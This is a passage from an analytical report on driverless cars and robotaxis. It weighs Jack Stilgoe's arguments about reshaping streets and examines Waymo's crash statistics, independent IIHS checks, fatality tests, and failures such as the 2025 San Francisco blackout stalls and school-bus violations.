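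Some people resisted, including a Michigan couple who collected about 15 warning cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. By 1930, though, most people accepted that streets were mainly for cars and that pedestrians had to look after themselves. Cities spent the next four decades rebuilding to match. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that this was neither a natural evolution nor "the choice of a democratic majority".

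The history fits Stilgoe's view well in one respect. The car's supporters changed people's habits before they rebuilt most of the roads, and they presented the result as the inevitable consequence of a new age. It is harder to show that the public would have chosen differently. Cincinnati did vote on the speed device, and it lost seven to one according to a local newspaper's headline, although the vote may not have been a fair test because the opponents had far more money. Norton also cites historians who disagree with him, such as Scott Bottles, who concluded that in Los Angeles "the public decided" to make room for cars.

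Robotaxi companies also have less reason to repeat the campaign today. The motor clubs needed to shift blame for a rising number of deaths, and a robotaxi company with a good safety record has little need to do that. California has even loosened its jaywalking rules as robotaxis have spread there. Since 2023, its police have been able to ticket jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. Delays are a more likely motive, since an operator may start asking for enforcement if pedestrians keep stepping out and its cars can't get down a busy street.

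### Lock-in

Stilgoe's main worry about fitting streets to driverless cars is lock-in, which happens when past choices make a better alternative too expensive to adopt. Suppose a city can lay out a district for robotaxis, with benefits worth $10 million a year, or for buses and bicycles, with benefits worth $12 million a year. Either layout costs $50 million and lasts ten years. If the city has built neither, it should choose buses and bicycles, because their net benefit over the decade is $70 million, compared with $50 million for robotaxis.

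But if the city has just built the robotaxi layout, keeping it brings in $100 million, while switching brings in $120 million and costs another $50 million, so the council would be right to keep the worse layout. The city can choose again when the layout wears out after ten years. But by then the bus company may have closed routes and developers may have built homes that suit only people who travel by car, and those changes last much longer than the equipment.

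In the Wilson Center interview, Stilgoe gives the example of Phoenix, where people depend so heavily on cars that it is hard to imagine an alternative. His other example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker, because the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any other layout was better. He also says planners in Singapore are ready to design a neighbourhood around driverless cars without knowing what the technology will look like.

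The danger depends on what a city builds. A city can paint over a pickup bay in an afternoon, and a sensor on a lamp post will need replacing anyway, but a guideway like Morgantown's can last 50 years. A cautious city could begin with the changes that are easiest to undo and those it would want even if robotaxi service ended, such as protected crossings.

Most streets already suit private cars, so leaving them alone doesn't avoid lock-in. In *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, O'Malley (2026) describes living just outside London, where parked vehicles crowd narrow streets built before cars. He has a reasonable bus service but still feels he needs a car. He argues that if buses and taxis had no drivers to pay, they could run often and all night, and people might give up their cars because they could always get home. He and Stilgoe could both be right, in different places. Robotaxis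 will reduce dependence on private cars if they mainly replace car ownership, but increase it if they mainly replace buses and walking.

### Streets that stayed the same

Stilgoe said in the Wilson Center interview that he didn't believe companies could manage with existing infrastructure, even in the short term. He was wrong about physical infrastructure. In early 2021, Waymo's driverless service covered about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix. It has since spread to 14 cities, mostly on streets that nobody rebuilt for it.

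London will be a harder test. Chan (2026) describes a Wayve car avoiding jaywalkers and cyclists and getting through roadworks on a test run there. Stilgoe told The New World that success in one place "doesn't at all mean that it'll work in another". Waymo (2026) says its software "safely generalises to new environments", but the same announcement describes local drivers covering tens of thousands of miles in London, and engineers using that experience to train the software in a simulation of the city. So the software does transfer, but with a lot of local preparation.

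A supporter of Stilgoe's could reply that the preparation, the maps and the remote staff are all attachments. That is true, and it means Mindell's claim holds. But the company pays to maintain these attachments, so they don't show that roads or pedestrians will have to change. A broader definition of an attachment makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a city.

### What a year of debate costs

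Public deliberation takes time, and people die on the roads in the meantime. O'Malley points out that 1,538 people died on Britain's roads in 2025 and argues that every day without the technology means unnecessary deaths. The number of deaths a pause would cause depends on how much driving the cars would have done. If Britain paused for a year, and a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would otherwise have driven 1% of the miles, about 12 more people would die that year. If the pause delayed the whole rollout by a year, and the cars would eventually do half of all driving, it would lead to around 600 more deaths in total. Britain could avoid some of those deaths by adopting software that had improved elsewhere.

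This argument is strong against a pause but much weaker against debate, because a city can discuss pickup bays and crossing rules while a few dozen cars are already on its streets. Britain is trying something like this. Highways News' *A fascinating social experiment* reports that British cities will have a say in regulating the cars and the local transport minister wants government to be "in the driving seat".

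Debate can still delay self-driving cars. O'Malley reports that the GMB union has called for a slower rollout so that the government can plan for the effect on taxi drivers. He thinks slowing down would be a mistake, but anyone who wants the public to choose has to accept that it may choose a slower rollout.

In 1980 the philosopher of technology David Collingridge pointed out that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is expensive. A small early fleet of self-driving cars eases the problem, because a city can watch how people behave around the cars before building anything permanent.

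### Evidence that would count against Stilgoe

Roads and people always change, so a view that predicts only that they will change can hardly be wrong. It also needs predictions that could turn out to be false.

Mindell's part of the case would look wrong, for practical purposes, if driverless cars came to need almost no outside help. Requests for remote help per mile would fall towards zero, and a company could start service in an unfamiliar country without local mapping or test driving. Waymo's California figures show no such fall yet, but the comparison covers only two quarters.

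To test whether self-driving cars change their surroundings, researchers could compare cities that have many robotaxis with similar cities that have few. They would record new fences, roadside transmitters, pickup areas and crossing rules, and measure how long pedestrians wait before crossing. If the two groups of cities still looked alike after ten years, the 1920s would be a poor guide to driverless cars.

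Lock-in would be less of a worry if a city that had adapted its streets for robotaxis later gave the space to buses or cyclists without unusual expense. It would also be less of a worry if car ownership fell and bus use held steady where robotaxis were common.

The case for public choice is the hardest to test. Researchers could compare cities that had a say in regulating the cars with cities whose states overruled them, looking at which neighbourhoods got the service, who had to change their habits and how many people died while officials deliberated. If having a say only delayed the cars, Stilgoe could no longer argue that it gives people better streets, though he could still argue that they have a right to decide what happens on them.

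## Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that average drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are roughly 1,024 for average drivers and 183 for Waymo, or 82% fewer. These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

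Three is a small number, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's count of serious crashes may still rise. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about three instead of 38. Six months later the expected number had grown by 20, but the actual number was still about three. This may be partly because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. That crash is probably not in the total yet, because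 Waymo's city figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area so far, which is probably a fatal one in Tempe in 2025. Even if the total doubled to six, the reduction would be 90%.

### Building the comparison

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with its own reports and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, when the record covered 56.7 million miles.

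NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to serious injuries, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on it.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the lower number would make an average fleet look nearly 80% worse than average.

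Where the cars drive matters more than either of these. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo splits each region into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 32 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers, so an error there would affect the whole result. But even if the true San Francisco rate were half what Waymo calculates, the cars would still have had 93% fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers.

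The benchmark leaves out freeways, where people crash less often per mile. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) describes a similar exclusion in another study as a bias against human drivers. Waymo's cars had done little of their driving on freeways, so the exclusion is not a bias, and comparing their city driving with a human average that included freeways would be less fair. However, the record can't show how the cars perform on freeways, which Waymo withdrew from twice in 2026.

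Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more per mile late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving late at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

### An outside count

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi count, whereas Waymo adds estimated crashes to the human count.

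Researchers read the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and well-known company name. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this standard or might have. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, almost the same as the company's own figure.

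Teoh and colleagues' judgments were subjective, but they fit the federal data, which showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes they rated reportable and 16% of those they rated not reportable.

Teoh and colleagues' results differ a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. Waymo reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but it counts only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction there. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high, and its correction for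 unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5.

Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city in those years, so a higher benchmark is right in principle, but it is less clear that it should be that much higher. Waymo publishes its mileage and the human crash counts for each cell, so an outside statistician could check this.

The IIHS study's analysis was independent of Waymo, but the company supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a reason to be careful with those descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from operators' accounts which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced the model. Human readers may be less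 influenced by it, but the contact data are more reliable evidence.

### Hit from behind

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. These are its figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
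| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Without rear-end crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89%.

The obvious explanation is that a car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little about the driver behind. The IIHS data support this. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no difference. Jang, using contact data from all American operators, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another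 vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

Another possible explanation is that robotaxis brake more sharply, or stop in odder places, than the driver behind expects. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This doesn't rule out sharp braking, because a car hit while braking is still moving. The better evidence against this explanation is that Waymos seem to get rear-ended less often than human-driven cars, and certainly not much more often. Still, gentler braking might have prevented some of the 88 crashes. Waymo could use its sensor logs to check how its cars were braking just before each crash, but nobody has the same information for the human drivers in the benchmark.

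Other drivers' mistakes explain many of the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and describes as striking how many involved serious errors by someone else. In one, a pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

The intersection figure is more surprising. Jang found that crashes between a turning vehicle and an oncoming one made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, even though turning left across oncoming traffic seems like one of the software's hardest tasks. Operators may plan routes that avoid the worst left turns, which would reduce these crashes without any improvement in driving. That explanation can't be tested with Jang's data, which cover only crashes, not successful turns.

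### Which human driver?

All these comparisons use an average of human drivers that includes drunk and exhausted people. Waymo defends this by saying that it measures what happens when its cars join existing traffic. Teoh and colleagues think that is a legitimate question, but that it is also legitimate to ask how the cars compare with someone driving well.

Waymo has its own model of a driver who is sober and paying attention, called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. Waymo therefore uses the model in simulations of particular crashes.

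The crash totals can still show how rarely a human would have to crash to match Waymo. Each row of the table compares Waymo with an imagined driver, whose crash rate is in the first column as a share of the average driver's. The 70% row is a rough guess at the rate for sober drivers, since drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths and probably drive a small share of the miles.

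| Driver's crash rate | Serious-injury crashes (Waymo) | Any-injury crashes (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (average) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 70% | 93% fewer | 74% fewer | 55% fewer |
| 50% | 90% fewer | 64% fewer | 37% fewer |
| 20% | 74% fewer | 11% fewer | 58% more |

Waymo has fewer serious crashes than any plausible human driver used for comparison, but its advantage in minor crashes shrinks quickly as that driver gets better. Even good drivers would find it hard to reach the bottom row, because they also get hit at red lights.

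British law holds self-driving cars to a different standard, that of a careful and competent driver. This standard concerns how someone drives, and it requires more than attention. An attentive driver reacts quickly when a child runs into the road, but a careful driver has already slowed down because there is a school nearby.

In the Santa Monica crash, the robotaxi hit the girl at a much lower speed than Waymo's model of an attentive driver would have, but a careful driver who had chosen to pass the school slightly more slowly would probably have stopped in time. The choice of human driver for comparison can therefore change whether the robotaxi looks safer.

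One crash isn't enough to tell how Waymo compares with careful drivers in general. Driverless cars don't get tired, so they could crash far less often than careful drivers and still make mistakes that no careful driver would make, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### What the record says about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is a short record. If people die at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of a fleet with the same rate driving *m* miles without a death is

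$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

An analyst can say with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower once this chance falls to 5%, which happens when λ*m* reaches about 3. The US has about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the fleet needs to drive about 270 million miles with no deaths.

Waymo has just reached that distance. News and crash reports point to three deaths by late 2026 in crashes that involved its cars, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful test.

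Two of them are the deaths Slotkin counts. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks Waymo incidents, describes the San Francisco pile-up, in January 2025, as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside. The motorcyclist died in Tempe that September. That Waymo was also empty, according to Boing Boing (2025). The federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes it slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. The third death, in Dallas, happened after the period covered by the published data and outside the five areas they cover.

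That leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles, compared with three expected at the national rate. Human-driven cars with that rate would have two or fewer deaths over the same distance about 42% of the time, so this comparison doesn't show whether driverless cars are more or less deadly.

But this comparison is again unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while Waymo's two include any fatal crash involving one of its cars. The IIHS data allow a fairer test. In the four cities Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six. The chance of two or fewer would then be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

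The next table shows how many miles a fleet needs before its record demonstrates a lower rate.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed against the national death rate | Miles needed against the rate of involvement in fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so its record could pass the easier test soon if nobody else dies. But each further death would add roughly 70 million miles to the distance needed, so passing could take a long time.

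A test that counted only deaths the cars caused would be more favourable. Slotkin says Waymo was at fault in neither of the first two deaths, and an average fleet would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths in this distance, which is right at the threshold. But who was at fault is much easier to dispute than whether someone died.

Deaths may have fallen, but by less than the 95% drop in serious crashes. If deaths had also fallen by 95%, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of seeing two or more would be only 4%. Both deaths followed reckless driving by other people, which a robotaxi can seldom prevent. Waymo's simulations are consistent with this. The company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, but only 82% when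 it replaced the other driver.

### Empty cars, insurance claims and city totals

Empty robotaxis lower the injury rate without preventing any crashes, because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

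Some Waymos drive without passengers, which affects how severe their crashes are more than how many there are. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in the proportion Jang found, its 183 injury crashes would have become about 285, still 72% below the human benchmark. Airbags provide another check because Waymo's fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% below the benchmark.

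Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records. People claim for crashes that they never report to the police, and liability claims are some evidence of fault, because people make them when they think the other side should pay. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

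Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models and found reductions of 86% and 90%. These newer cars often have automatic braking and other aids, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains. So Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to comparing new cars with old ones. But Waymo staff co-wrote the study, which covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

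Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association for American mutual insurers, wants credible data on the causes of losses and the cost of repairs as well as the number of losses. That is reasonable for anyone setting a premium, because a car with many lidar sensors could crash a fifth as often and still be expensive to insure. The lack of such data does much less to weaken the claim that fewer people get hurt.

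Streetsblog NYC (2026) raises a different objection, that streets haven't become safer in the cities where Waymo operates. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. (The article calls this a 2.6% rise, but those numbers give 0.4%.) In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

The Phoenix figures are almost no evidence about Waymo, because its driverless cars drove only about 0.03% of the area's non-freeway miles in 2023. San Francisco's figures are more informative, since Waymo drove about 37 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. If Waymo's benchmark is right and each of those miles replaced one driven by a person, the police would have recorded roughly 150 fewer injury crashes, equal to about 5% of the city's total. The real effect must be smaller, because many of the miles were driven without passengers or outside the city, and some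 passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide it, but that explanation will become less plausible as the fleet grows. If robotaxis come to do a tenth of San Francisco's driving and injuries still haven't fallen, either the benchmark is wrong or the cars are adding traffic instead of replacing it.

Critics also want more evaluations that don't depend on Waymo, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Quartz summarises. The IIHS study partly meets that demand, but it ends in 2024 and covers less than a fifth of the current mileage.

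### Other operators

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. For other companies, outsiders can only count crashes.

Teoh and colleagues counted ten Zoox crashes up to the end of 2024 that someone would or might have reported to the police. Without the miles driven, that count doesn't show how often Zoox's cars crash. Cruise had 50 such crashes, 41 of which involved driverless cars. In 29% of those 41, one vehicle hit the side of another at roughly a right angle, compared with 17% for Waymo. The researchers thought Cruise's car was mainly responsible, or might have been, in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These differences amount to a few crashes, and the two fleets drove in different places.

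Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网, citing the news site Electrek. Average drivers in Waymo's cities would have had between one and two injury crashes in that distance, and almost certainly none with a serious injury, so even a perfect record would not have shown that Tesla's cars were safer. Tesla's more recent total of ten million miles would be much more useful if they were all unsupervised, since average drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes in that distance. That would still be too few miles to judge serious injuries, because a fleet needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the average driver.

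Even less is known about the Chinese operators. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide together run thousands of cars, but China appears to have no public counterpart to the American crash file, so comparable rates can't be calculated for them.

Researchers can accidentally fill these gaps with Waymo's results, so a statistic about "driverless cars" may describe one company. This can happen because operators fill in the federal form differently. When the driver's seat is empty, Waymo enters "none" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting crashes with no driver between 2021 and 2024 returns 456, of which 455 are Waymo's.

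Waymo's record shows what is possible with its sensors, maps, remote staff and cautious choice of streets. Another company may use fewer sensors, expand faster or supervise its software less carefully. Uber and Cruise each ended its self-driving programme after one of its cars seriously injured or killed a pedestrian. Slotkin wants the government to make every operator report its miles. Teoh and colleagues want the same, with the figures broken down by month, location and whether anyone was supervising. Until that happens, cities will have to decide whether to welcome Zoox or Tesla without knowing how often their cars crash.

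## Failures that crash rates leave out

Crash rates count only collisions, so they leave out a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, drives past a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. Waymo's record on these failures is much less impressive than its crash record. Several of the failures affected many of its cars at once, because the cars share software and remote staff.

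### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco that Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer.

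According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, they began sending requests faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which made the traffic worse. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended rides and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

Over those eleven hours, the cars had 1,593 stoppage events, which California's rules define as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped almost twice on average.

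Not all of these stops were at dark signals. Waymo lists other causes, including erratic human drivers, congestion and ordinary delays such as a crowded merge. It adds that confirming whether a car needed help would require an expert to review each stop. But the count leaves out how long the stops lasted. A two-minute wait and a forty-minute wait each count once, and both cars may have eventually driven on. Even if every stop had been as short as the definition allows, the total would be 53 hours.

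Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports a more flattering figure of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed that day. The two figures are compatible. Even if every stoppage had happened at a different dark signal, at least 77% of the crossings would have involved no two-minute stop. That is a fairly good record for the driving software, but the city had to deal with the stops within a few hours.

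San Francisco gave its account two weeks after Waymo, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Between 2 pm and midnight, the city received 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars at known locations, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, because suspending rides doesn't clear the cars off the streets. In seven incidents, stuck Waymos blocked the city's buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency thinks these are undercounts because its staff were too busy to record everything.

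The city's records also fit poorly with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the requests began to pile up, and had to move a Waymo so that more units could get in.

#### How a queue stops a fleet

The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure," not a failure of the cars' software. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considers several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the staff, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting a surge of requests. Waymo's account points to the surge. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular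 order.

A simple model shows how a surge can stop so many cars. Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each car drives for *T* minutes on average before it needs an answer, and the staff can give *C* answers a minute. If requests arrive faster than that, the queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only *C* new requests a minute. The average wait is then

$$W = \frac{N}{C} - T$$

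A fleet of 800 cars moving at 15 mph would send one request a minute at the usual rate of about one per 200 miles. Suppose the company has enough staff to answer 20 a minute. If a blackout makes each car send a request for every 20 minutes of driving, 40 requests a minute arrive at first. Half the cars end up waiting, each for 20 minutes, even though the company has enough staff for twenty times the normal load.

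Either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests the software sends would remove the wait. The software change is cheaper to maintain because the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo has responded mostly by reducing how often its cars ask remote operators for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. The company also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity.

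Fewer confirmations give staff fewer chances to catch a mistake at a dark junction, and cars can receive blackout alerts only while the phone network works. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reported that within days of the outage, people were asking what the cars would do in a major earthquake, when a stalled fleet might block evacuation routes. An earthquake could cut power and phone service together. A fleet can also stall while the power is on, as happened one evening in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技 attributed that stoppage to Baidu's cloud system.

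### Ambulances and fire engines

During the blackout, an ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma and 7th Streets came upon a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

In all, dispatchers called that hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were answering the city's emergency calls, and there were about 40% more of those than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA reports that the mayor had also had to do this in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response.

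The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am that day and recorded three blockages, which affected about one call in 270. That is a small share, but a 40-minute delay can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

Robotaxis also get in the way on ordinary days. San Francisco's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said Waymos were now frequently blocking access to fire stations, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026). "Their default is to freeze," he said. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.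 By July, NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and was demanding a solution from the cars' makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

A human driver who has stopped in a bad place usually moves when someone shouts, but removing a stuck self-driving car takes a firefighter several steps. The firefighter tries hand signals first, then talks to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away.

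No one has published a rate for these failures. Fire chiefs hear about the worst cases, and a growing fleet will block more fire stations even if each car blocks them no more often than before. Human drivers block fire engines too, but cities don't keep the counts needed to compare them with robotaxis. The evidence shows that the problem is recurring, but not that robotaxis are worse than the same number of human-driven cars.

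### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The fault began when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and set off again while the stop arm was still out. The engineer Missy Cummings had suspected a flawed update, and Waymo's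 report supports her explanation. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It corrected the software on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 Austin's school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to Education Week (2026). Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and he asks what evidence should make a company take its fleet off the road when cameras have recorded its cars breaking the law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

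At least one of the later cases had a different cause, a remote agent's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin on the morning of 12 January. Its software correctly stopped for the bus, and it was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then went past, and the Waymo sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth driver went past, an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still extended, and one more car followed.

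Audacy reports another violation in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

This may make the fix look worse than it was. The faulty release was on the roads for about two months, while the period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing. Incidents per school bus encountered would be a much better measure. Austin's count had reached 19 by late November and rose by only four in the next two months, though those included the Christmas holidays. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that a query is not a finding and that Waymo says it has had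 no school-bus citations since March. If so, ending the problem took about six months from the first known case, on 22 September 2025, although Waymo thought it had fixed it in two.

### Closed lanes and police officers

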